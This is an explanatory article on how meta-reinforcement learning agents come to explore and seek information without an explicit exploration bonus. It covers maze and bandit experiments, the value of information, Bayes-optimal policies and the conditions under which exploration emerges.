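# Learned exploration and information-seeking in meta-reinforcement learning agents

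## What it means for an agent to learn how to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train one agent by reward on many related tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new task from experience within it. Agents trained this way often gather information before they use it. For example, they search an unfamiliar maze on the first visit and take a shorter route on the second, or they pick a low-reward option because the result shows which other option gives a high reward. In many of these experiments, researchers neither wrote a rule for exploring nor rewarded exploration itself. The agents may have acquired a policy that gathers information when doing so increases reward, which is weaker than a drive for information and would lead to different behaviour in some situations.

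### An agent in a maze

In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a numerical reward after each action. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put an agent in a small, randomly generated maze containing a target block. The reward was +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall, and −0.04 for each time step.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, the value in the maze experiment, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In these mazes, the time penalty dominates the return. Ignoring the discount and wall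 hits, an agent collects about −1.1 if it finds the target after 52 steps, about −0.6 if it finds it after 39, and −10 if it wanders for the full 250 steps of an attempt.

The maze is also partially observable. The agent gets a low-resolution picture of what lies in front of it and never sees the map. Two corridors that look the same may lead to different places, and an agent without memory cannot tell which one it has already tried. Its policy therefore has to take the past into account, unlike in the simplest textbook problems, where the current observation contains everything relevant to the next decision.

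### Slow learning across mazes, fast learning within one

Ordinary reinforcement learning could train an agent to find the target quickly in a single maze, but what the agent learned would be of little use in another maze. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 maze configurations and tested it on 1,000 others. The agent had two attempts, or episodes, in each maze, with the layout and target unchanged. The episodes on one task make up a trial. The agent kept its memory from the first episode to the second and started the next trial with a blank one.

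Learning happens at two speeds in this arrangement. In the outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm works through many trials and slowly changes the weights of the agent's neural network. The inner loop is the fast adaptation that those weights produce within one trial. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, made the separation plain by freezing the weights after training. Only the network's internal activations could change from then on, and the agent still improved within each new task. (Their vocabulary can confuse: they call the whole run on one task an episode and, in the bandit experiments, a single choice within it a trial.)

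The inner loop needs somewhere to store what has happened. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step using the latest observation, action and reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) instead use a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It takes the recent sequence of actions, observations and rewards as input, up to the length of its context window. Improvement that comes from the contents of memory or context, with the weights fixed, is called in-context reinforcement learning. Some meta-RL methods do change weights within a trial, but as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the best-known of them must collect whole episodes before each update, whereas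 a memory-based agent can respond to a single observation.

What the outer loop maximises matters a good deal. In Duan and colleagues' design it is the expected discounted reward over the whole trial, averaged over mazes:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and t runs through every step of both episodes. The sum does not restart at the episode boundary. Time spent in the first episode on locating the target therefore counts in favour of the policy if it shortens the second. Beck and colleagues describe the same point by treating the trial as one long, partially observable task whose hidden part is the identity of the maze. Finding out which maze this is then becomes one more step on the way to reward.

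Counting only successful attempts, the trained agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It succeeded more than 99% of the time in both, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second path was no longer than the first. Since the maze and the weights were the same in both episodes, the improvement has to come from what the agent carried over in memory. However, the agent occasionally lost track of where the target had been and searched all over again. The figures also come from the best of several training runs, whose performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives a more confident account than these results, describing meta-RL as appealing because the agent will automatically learn from data whatever properties its environment demands.

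### Exploration by design and exploration by the trained policy

Most research on exploration concerns the training process. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so designers add a mechanism that makes it try alternatives. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) sorts these mechanisms into families that include random action choice, bonuses for uncertain options, rewards for novelty, and sampling from the agent's beliefs. Most of them appear in their simplest form in bandits, which are tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", whose payoffs are unknown at first.

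Under the crudest rule, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward so far.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, scores each arm by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average payoff. In the version that Duan and colleagues tested, the bonus for arm i is c√(2 log t / Tᵢ), where t is the number of time steps, Tᵢ is the number of times that arm has been pulled, and c is a constant that the designer tunes. With c = 1 and 52 pulls so far, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 50 pulls scores about 1.0, and an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 2 pulls scores about 2.5. UCB pulls the second arm next because its larger bonus outweighs its lower average.

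Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it will sometimes be chosen even without an exploration bonus.

Novelty rewards change the agent's reward itself, adding a bonus for observations that are rare or hard to predict. But a novel observation may not be informative, so an agent can collect this bonus without learning anything. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At startup the agent can choose an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display dark, or a play mode, in which the display keeps producing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule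 that generates them, so it learns nothing from the display. They prove that, under a common count-based novelty bonus and a scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. The same is true of rewards for surprising observations at every discount factor below 1. These results concern optimal policies, so they do not depend on accidents of training. Viteri and colleagues also identify rewards that avoid the problem, including total undiscounted information gain when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability.

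People designed all of these methods by hand. In learned exploration, the trained policy gathers information by itself with its weights fixed, as when the maze agent searches during its first episode. Beck and colleagues reserve "exploration" for what the agent does within a trial and call the search in the outer loop "meta-exploration". Their example is a robot cook that enters a new kitchen and opens every cabinet. A random rule would have the robot move its arms aimlessly, while the trained policy goes to the places where kitchens differ, because those differences determined how well it cooked in training.

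Learned exploration can match hand-written rules, at least on small problems. Duan and colleagues trained a network on random bandits and compared its total reward with that of the rules. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, it averaged 78.7, against 78.0 for UCB, 74.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind UCB, 438.9 to 457.6, but stayed ahead of Thompson sampling at 427.2. The network had no formula for uncertainty and no exploration bonus. The outer loop trained it to balance testing arms against pulling the ones that seemed best, because doing so raised reward.

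Even these experiments usually build some randomness into training. Wang and colleagues included an entropy term, which favours policies that keep their action probabilities spread out. They reduced its weight from 1.0 to zero over training in their bandit experiments but kept a small amount in two later tasks. Rentschler and Roberts trained on data from agents that acted entirely at random. Both methods supply varied experience from which the outer loop can learn that seeking information increases reward, but neither specifies that the finished policy should seek it. Other methods are harder to classify. Beck and colleagues describe agents that receive a reward during training for reducing uncertainty about the task, which designers sometimes phase out before training ends. The finished policy then explores on its own, but because it was rewarded for exploring during training, these agents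 are poor evidence that task reward is enough.

### What the designers still decide

Saying that no one specified the exploration therefore means only that the designers wrote no exploration rule into the policy and added no bonus for gathering information. They still made many other choices. As Beck and colleagues put it, meta-RL shifts human effort from designing the learning algorithm to designing the training environments and the form of what the agent can learn.

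In the maze experiment, those choices reward exploration almost directly. The layout stays the same for two episodes and the agent's memory persists between them, so the target's location is worth remembering. The objective counts both episodes, and a penalty on every step means that a shorter second path scores higher. If the maze changed after every attempt, the agent would have nothing useful to carry over. Rentschler and Roberts propose three similar conditions for exploration in general: a task that repeats, a memory that reaches back far enough, and training that connects early actions with late rewards, though their own experiments cast some doubt on the third. A designer who knows these conditions can produce exploration on purpose without programming it explicitly, so the usual word for the result, "emergent", should not be taken to mean accidental.

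Agents built on language models can also bring exploratory habits from earlier training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a search agent that received a reward of 1 for a final answer that exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. A variant also received a bonus of 0.1 whenever the set of paragraph titles it retrieved appeared in no other attempt in the same training batch. The agent without the bonus gained more in capability, which suggests that the bonus was unnecessary, but the comparison is uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the variant's training at step 700 of 1,000. Before any of this training, the model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem. Training on correct answers only slightly extended that variety, though it may have taught the agent to search better.

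### A drive, or a policy that explores when it pays

Rentschler and Roberts observe that exploration is everywhere in humans and animals but, unlike hunger or pain, has no clear biological mechanism that directly rewards it. Like hunger, a drive for information in an artificial agent would persist across goals and compete with them, even when the information does not increase reward. The more cautious phrase "information-seeking tendency" refers only to a regular disposition to gather information, whatever produces it.

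Theory gives some reason to expect the conditional kind of policy. Beck and colleagues stress that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises future returns. Their robot cook could learn something by studying the decorations on the kitchen wall, but a perfectly trained one would ignore them. Real training is imperfect, however, and might leave an agent with a cruder habit of looking at whatever is new, if that habit did well enough on the training tasks. Watching an agent search a maze cannot show which policy it has learned, because both would make it search.

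Four tests can help separate them. One is whether the agent gives up reward for information, for instance by taking a detour to a map when guessing the target directly would earn more on average in the current episode. Giving up reward this way shows that the information-gathering is more than a by-product of chasing immediate reward, although a drive and a conditional policy would both produce this behavior.

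Another question is whether the agent's habit of exploring carries over to new rewards. If the target block stops giving reward and an unfamiliar object starts to, an agent that learned only a routine for finding red blocks will fail, but one that learned a more general way of searching may still succeed.

Once an agent with a conditional policy has found the target, it should stop exploring and go straight there in later episodes. If it keeps wandering, the reason need not be a drive to explore. Duan and colleagues thought the maze agent searched again in its second episode because it had forgotten where the target was.

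The hardest test to pass by accident is whether an agent keeps gathering information when the information is useless. For example, the target could be in plain view, in a maze that will change after this attempt, with a penalty of 0.04 for each step spent looking down a side corridor. An agent that still checked the side corridors, and kept doing so under different goals, would look much more like one with a drive to gather information.

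## When information is worth its price

In the maze, a step down a side corridor costs 0.04 whether or not the agent learns anything there. Whether the step is worth taking depends on how much extra reward the agent can expect to earn by acting on what it sees. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. It is the best return the agent can expect if it observes first and chooses afterwards, minus the best return it can expect if it chooses straight away. Subtracting the cost of observing gives the net value:

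net value = Eₒ[ maxₐ E(R | a, o) ] − maxₐ E(R | a) − c

R is the return, a is an action, o is a possible result of the observation, and c is the cost. Eₒ is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent can choose a different action for each result in the first term, but has to pick one action for all of them in the second.

### Why a free look cannot hurt

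If observing costs nothing, the net value cannot be negative. The proof takes two lines, in which a* is the action the agent would choose without looking:

maxₐ E(R | a, o) ≥ E(R | a*, o), for every result o

Eₒ[ maxₐ E(R | a, o) ] ≥ E(R | a*) = maxₐ E(R | a), after averaging over o

The agent can always ignore the result and take a* anyway, so being able to choose after seeing the result cannot lower the expected value. Mathematically, the mean of a maximum is at least the maximum of the means.

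The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that people who use the extra evidence can expect to do at least as well as people who ignore it. Others had reached similar results earlier, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey wrote a version in a note he never published, Hosiasson made a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

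Under the theorem, a free observation can be worth nothing. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that its expected gain is above zero only if the result might change the decision.

### A safe arm and an unknown arm

Suppose a bandit has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm that either always gives 1, with probability 0.3, or always gives 0. An agent with a single pull should take the safe arm, because the unknown arm's expected reward is only 0.3.

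With N pulls, the agent can try the unknown arm once, keep pulling it if it returns 1, and switch to the safe arm if it returns 0. On average, the first pull earns 0.3 and each later pull earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The expected total is 0.3 + 0.65(N − 1), compared with 0.5N for always pulling the safe arm.

| Number of pulls | Always safe | Try the unknown arm once | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
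| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Trying the unknown arm lowers expected reward by 0.2 on the first pull and raises it by 0.15 on each later one, so it takes two later pulls to make up the loss. If the arm had only a 10% chance of being good, trying it would break even at 9 pulls in total, and at a 1% chance it would break even at 99. An agent with enough pulls left should therefore test even options that are almost certainly worse than the one it knows.

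Discounting future rewards makes exploration less valuable. Even if the bandit went on forever, trying the original arm would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above 4/7, or about 0.57.

In the same bandit, an agent can also learn something of no value. Suppose it has one pull left and can get a free hint about the unknown arm, and the hint is right 60% of the time whether the arm is good or bad. A favourable hint raises the probability that the arm is good from 30% to about 39%. The safe arm is still the better choice, so the hint has no value. If the hint were right 80% of the time, a favourable one would raise the probability to about 63%. The agent would then switch arms, so the hint would have a value of 0.05. With these payoffs, a hint has to be right more than 70% of the time to have any value. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty would be rewarded for getting the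 60% hint too.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The example is easy to calculate because a single pull removes all uncertainty about the unknown arm. In most tasks, an observation only changes the probabilities, and what the agent should observe next depends on what it has seen so far. The standard way to extend the calculation to such tasks is the Bayes-adaptive decision process, which treats the agent's belief as part of the state.

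The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. *VariBAD* (2019), a meta-RL method, uses the term "hyper-state" for the combination of the agent's situation and its belief. As in related work, the reward for an action is the expected reward under the current belief. Even if the agent doesn't know which maze it is in, it knows its belief and can work out how each possible observation would change that belief, so exploration becomes a planning problem.

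For a bandit with k pulls left, the value of holding belief b is:

V(b, k) = maxₐ Σᵣ p(r | a, b) [ r + γ V(b′, k − 1) ], with V(b, 0) = 0

Here p(r | a, b) is the probability of reward r from arm a under the current belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees that reward. In a maze, the agent's position would appear alongside b. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal, which means no other policy has a higher expected return given the initial belief.

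The equation can be solved backwards from the last pull. In the two-arm example with γ = 1, the agent should take the safe arm when it has one or two pulls left, and the last two pulls earn a total of 1.0. With three pulls left, the safe arm gives 0.5 now and 1.0 later. The unknown arm gives an average of 0.3 now and 1.3 later, because the agent has a 30% chance of earning 2 on the remaining pulls and a 70% chance of earning 1. Compared with the safe arm, trying the unknown arm loses 0.2 immediately and gains 0.3 afterwards.

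That later gain encourages exploration without an added exploration bonus. It consists entirely of reward that the agent expects to collect, so it disappears when the information can't improve any later pull. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the optimal policy as choosing actions partly for their reward and partly for information that leads to more reward.

Thompson sampling ignores the time remaining. In the example, it would try the unknown arm with probability 0.3 on every pull until it learned the arm's reward, even on the last pull, when the information can no longer help. Over ten pulls it would average about 5.82, compared with 6.15 for the optimal policy. Much of the shortfall comes from delay, because taking the safe arm once before trying the unknown one lowers the expected total from 6.15 to 6.0. An agent told in advance which kind of arm it had would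 average 6.5, which is 0.35 more than the optimal policy without that information.

Solving the equation exactly is rarely practical. In a two-armed bandit where each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, each pull has four possible combinations of arm and reward, so 20 pulls have 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories. If each arm has its own fixed probability of reward, the agent only needs to remember the number of successes and failures on each arm, which leaves about 10,600 possible sets of counts from the start through the 20th pull. Most tasks have no such summary. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes planning over beliefs as generally intractable and uses meta-learning to approximate it.

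### Why training on many tasks points to the same policy

Amin and colleagues classify both Bayes-adaptive methods and meta-learning as "deliberate exploration" because both aim for the optimal balance between gathering information and using it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) draw a closer connection in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a mainly theoretical report, arguing that meta-training estimates the quantity that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises.

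Each training trial uses a randomly drawn task, and the network does not receive the task's identity. The outer loop increases the average return over these trials, which is therefore an estimate of the expected return under uncertainty about the task. The prior probability of each task is its frequency in training.

For example, in 1,000 trials of the two-arm bandit with three pulls each, the unknown arm is good in about 300. A policy that tries it first collects a total reward of about 1,600, while one that always pulls the safe arm collects 1,500. Training on reward therefore favours trying the unknown arm, and neither the designer nor the network has to represent the 0.3 probability that it is good.

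Sampling also explains how beliefs are updated. Training trials that begin with the same actions and observations come from different tasks, on average in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give. A network that has learned to do well across these trials will act as if it had updated its belief about the task, without explicitly calculating one.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, a Bayesian who has seen three heads in four tosses gives the next head a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. They trained a small recurrent network to predict sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states, when plotted, formed a grid much like the one obtained by counting heads and tails. This is the report's only trained example. Because a network that predicts coin tosses has no opportunity to explore, the example supports the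 claim about belief updating much more directly than the claim about exploration.

The argument also relies on training finding the best possible weights, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Whether training finds them depends on the network's memory, the training algorithm and the variety of tasks, among other things.

Even a perfectly trained policy is optimal only for the mix of tasks it trained on. An agent trained on ten-pull bandits whose unknown arm is good 30% of the time will try that arm. If the rate drops to 5% after training, the agent will earn 0.225 less reward per trial, on average, than it would by always pulling the safe arm.

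### How close trained networks come

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used 14 tasks of 20 steps each, chosen because their optimal solutions can be computed. Ten were prediction tasks. The other four were two-armed bandits, which matter more here because the agent's choices determine what it learns. Two of the bandits gave rewards of 0 or 1, with each arm's chance of giving a 1 redrawn for every episode. The other two gave rewards that varied around an unknown mean.

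The researchers trained recurrent networks on the bandit tasks using only reward and a small entropy term, then compared them with an agent that used Gittins indices. A Gittins index scores each arm on both its expected reward and what further pulls could reveal.

In the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the gap between the trained network's predicted probabilities and the optimal agent's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), summed over the 20 steps. In the bandits, they compared average total reward rather than actions, because a bandit can have several optimal policies. Across 500 episodes and ten training runs per task, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents on these measures. The runs differed early in training but converged on similar behaviour.

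This result shows that the networks' exploration lost them very little reward on the bandit tasks. They may still have made different choices from the optimal agent, since quite different choices may yield almost the same reward over 20 pulls. The benchmark may also be slightly inaccurate, because Gittins indices are exactly optimal for discounted bandits that never end, while these episodes stopped after 20 pulls.

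A separate network learned to translate memory states between the trained agent and the optimal agent, and the translated states were tested to see whether they produced the same output. Translating from the trained agent to the optimal one worked well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained agent keeps details that the optimal agent discards. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, while the trained agent may store them differently.

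The internal comparison is weaker evidence of learning than the match in outputs and rewards after training. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could translate even an untrained network's memory with little error. They suspect that a large random network tends to give each history a distinct state, so it holds a record of the evidence before any training. Finding that record does not show that the network has learned to use it.

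Memory still limits what training can achieve. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the last few steps as input, performance fell sharply. Extending the window to the full episode restored nearly all of the lost performance in some tasks but not in others.

These experiments are good evidence that reward can produce near-optimal exploration in small bandits, but much weaker evidence about mazes or kitchens, where no one can compute the optimum for comparison. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to reach it. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* adds an exploration bonus based on the agent's belief, which would be unnecessary if training on reward alone reliably found the optimum.

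### When looking does not pay

Good's theorem covers free observations, but most observations in reinforcement learning are not free. The agent may lose time or, as in the two-arm bandit, miss out on an action with higher expected reward. With two pulls, trying the unknown arm first gives up 0.2 in expected reward on the first pull, and the information adds only 0.15 on the second, so an optimal agent does not try it.

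If no later decision depends on the result, the observation has zero value, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only that the value is not negative. An agent that gives up any reward to make the observation then loses overall. The same is true once the agent has settled the question.

Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. He gives the example of a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option.

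Looking can hurt even a less perverse agent. Suppose an agent gets a free look at the unknown arm but then picks the better arm only with probability u. Its expected reward per pull is 0.15 + 0.5u, which exceeds the safe arm's 0.5 only if u is above 0.7. A network early in training may not yet use what it finds that reliably, in which case training on reward would discourage it from looking.

The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its options. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number, under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. Skyrms shows that it fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes.

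In one version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box that visibly holds $1,000. The player may look inside the closed box before choosing. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Cases like this probably matter less for agents trained to maximise average return over a known mix of tasks, which is close to the setting Good assumed.

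Finally, looking must not change what the agent is looking at, or anything else its reward depends on. Skyrms recalls a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works. Looking can also backfire when other people notice it, as when an employer finds out that an employee has been interviewing elsewhere. In the two-arm bandit, suppose the operator of the safe arm notices the agent inspecting the other one and cuts the safe payment from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent then expects 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 per pull after a free look, less than the 0.5 it would have earned by not looking.

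The Bayes-adaptive equation can handle such reactions if the agent's model of the task includes them, because looking is then an action with consequences like any other. Meta-training can also account for them if they occur in the training tasks. An agent trained only in mazes, where nothing responds to being watched, would have no chance to learn that looking can provoke a harmful reaction.

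## The conditions under which exploration appears without a bonus

In theory, then, training on reward can make an agent seek information before it acts. Two groups showed this in practice in November 2016, and almost nine years later Rentschler and Roberts tried to find out what it depends on. All three studies judged exploration mainly by the reward the agent collected. This is an imperfect test, because an agent that always takes the best-looking option also picks up information along the way.

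### Two experiments from 2016

In Duan and colleagues' bandits, each arm gave a reward of 0 or 1, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The hand-written rules in the comparison included UCB, Thompson sampling, Gittins indices, and a greedy rule that always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward. The table gives the average total reward in four of the nine settings.

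| Setting | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The greedy rule never gives up expected reward for information, yet Thompson sampling clearly beats it only in the last row. The greedy rule does well because its starting estimates make it try several arms when pulls fail. It starts every arm with an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, for an estimate of 1/2. An arm that fails on its first real pull drops to 1/3, and one that succeeds once and then fails twice drops to 2/5. In both cases, the rule moves on to an untried arm, whose estimate is still 1/2.

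Outscoring Thompson sampling is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to explore. With 10 pulls, the network scored only 0.1 more than the greedy rule. Longer bandits provide stronger evidence. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scored 36 more than the greedy rule, about 59% of the Gittins indices' lead over that rule. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins choices, it matched the Gittins score. The network could represent a better policy, so the shortfall apparently came from the difficulty of learning from reward.

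Another set of tasks were random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, where the rewards and the transitions between states were unknown. Over 10 episodes of 10 steps, the network earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-written method and 134.8 for a greedy one. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, less than the best method's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think the early lead came from exploiting sooner, because 10 episodes are too few to learn the whole problem. The network seems to have gained here by exploring less than its rivals, although *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this kind of training as creating an implicit need to explore each task as fast as possible.

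Wang and colleagues trained their network on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls. They measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses by pulling the worse arm. After 20,000 training bandits, the network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than Gittins indices. These results average the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical setting would probably do worse.

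Some of Wang and colleagues' other tasks needed no deliberate exploration. In one set of bandits, the two arms' chances of paying out always added up to 1, so pulling either arm revealed as much about the other as about itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can do well in this case by always choosing the arm it believes is better. In another task, the agent saw two unfamiliar images, one worth 1 and the other −1, and chose between them up to ten times. The trained agent picked the right image from the second choice onwards, but its first choice had to be a guess, so it gave up no expected reward to learn which image was better. Even with the better architecture and the best settings, only 43% of random starting weights led to top performance. The two groups had shown that reward could produce good behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, but only some of those tasks required the agent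 to explore on purpose. One that did was another bandit, which had an arm worth pulling only for the information it revealed.

### Repetition, memory and credit

Rentschler and Roberts propose three conditions for exploration to appear without a bonus: the task repeats, the agent's memory spans episodes, and training connects information-gathering with later rewards (long-horizon credit assignment).

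To test these conditions, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, to estimate the value of each action from its context. They used deep Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. The objective contained no exploration bonus.

The two test environments were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into holes and earns 1/t if it arrives at step t. After each episode, a new task replaces the old one with probability 1/n, so each task lasts n episodes on average. Scores are scaled so that random play averages 0 and an oracle scores 1. In the main setting, n was 30, the context held 1,024 tokens, and a reward in the next episode counted for 90% as much as one in the current episode. The agent scored 0.704 in the bandit and 0.670 in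 the gridworld.

Repetition and credit affect the value of exploring through their product. The current task continues into the next episode with probability 1 − 1/n, and training discounts that episode by a factor γ, so a reward there has weight γ(1 − 1/n). This weight is 0.87 in the main setting, 0.6 when n is 3, and 0 when n is 1. In the earlier bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm, trying the unknown arm was worthwhile only if the discount factor was above 0.57. An optimal agent would therefore still try it at n = 3, where the weight is just above that threshold.

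Setting γ to 0 removes credit and also makes the product 0. In the bandit experiments, however, removing credit lowered the score less than removing repetition did, so the score must measure something besides deliberate exploration.

### Shorter blocks and smaller memories

Scores fell steadily as blocks became shorter:

| Mean block length | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, gridworld |
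|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without repetition, but the scores don't establish this. When the task changes after every episode, nothing an agent learns carries over, so its score can be near zero however much it explores. Thompson sampling explores by construction, and its score collapses too. The trained agent's lead over Thompson sampling grows as blocks shorten, from 0.09 at a mean length of 30 to 0.23 at a mean length of 3. Exploration has less time to improve the score in short blocks, so much of that lead probably comes from exploiting quickly, as Duan and colleagues' network does.

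Cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 32 lowered the bandit score to −0.052. At 64 tokens the score was still 0.547, so the agent needed only modest memory for this task. It needed far more in the gridworld because the episodes are longer. The gridworld score fell to 0.120 at 256 tokens and to about zero at 64.

These results have the same ambiguity, since an agent that searches and then forgets scores as badly as one that never searches. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes an environment where the agent has to follow an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off. Searching for the path causes restarts and helps only if the agent remembers which steps were safe. The memory also has to contain the relevant information. When Wang and colleagues withheld past rewards from their network but kept its other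 inputs, it performed at chance.

A longer memory did not always help. The bandit agent scored 0.792 with a context of 256 tokens and 0.704 with 1,024. The margins of error overlap slightly, so some of the difference may be chance. Training also differed, because Rentschler and Roberts kept the number of tokens per batch constant by using 128 streams of experience per batch for the smaller context and 32 for the larger. A long context may also fill up with play from earlier tasks, which the agent has to learn to ignore.

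*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) argues that memory and exploration depend on each other. Memory lets an agent avoid repeating itself, while exploration reveals which parts of its history are worth keeping. The method still trains agents with novelty signals because it is meant for open-ended environments where task reward is very sparse or absent. The three conditions help little there, since without reward there is nothing to credit to earlier exploration.

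### Removing credit for later episodes

Rentschler and Roberts removed long-horizon credit by setting the discount between episodes to zero, so returns from later episodes no longer counted. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes those returns as the usual source of credit for exploration.

In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, well outside the margins of error. Rewards within an episode still counted, so the agent still had a reason to look for the goal and could use its memory of earlier attempts. Credit across episodes seems to have helped further.

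The agent's path shows how it searched more directly than its score does. Over ten runs on one grid, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on, so it learned to avoid them. It also spent about 73% of those later steps in the starting cell and the cell next to it, partly because it kept walking into walls. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

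Rentschler and Roberts report that removing credit between episodes made no appreciable difference in the bandit task, although they do not give the score. Training had given this agent no reason to sacrifice reward for information, yet its choices varied at first and then settled on an arm, much as an exploring agent's would.

### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling, which they call "pseudo-Thompson sampling". Thompson sampling needs a random draw for each arm, but a network that predicts rewards would normally give an average. However, a transformer's estimates can also shift with irrelevant details of its context, and these shifts may act like random draws. While the agent knows little, a small shift can change which arm looks best, so the agent tries several. As evidence builds up, one arm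 looks clearly better and the agent settles on it.

If they are right, an agent can appear to seek information even though training never credited any action for the information it produced. The agent would try uncertain arms, learn from them and earn more reward, but the benefit of learning would not explain why it tried them. Early variety in an agent's choices would then be weak evidence even for a conditional policy of exploring when doing so increases reward, let alone for a drive to explore.

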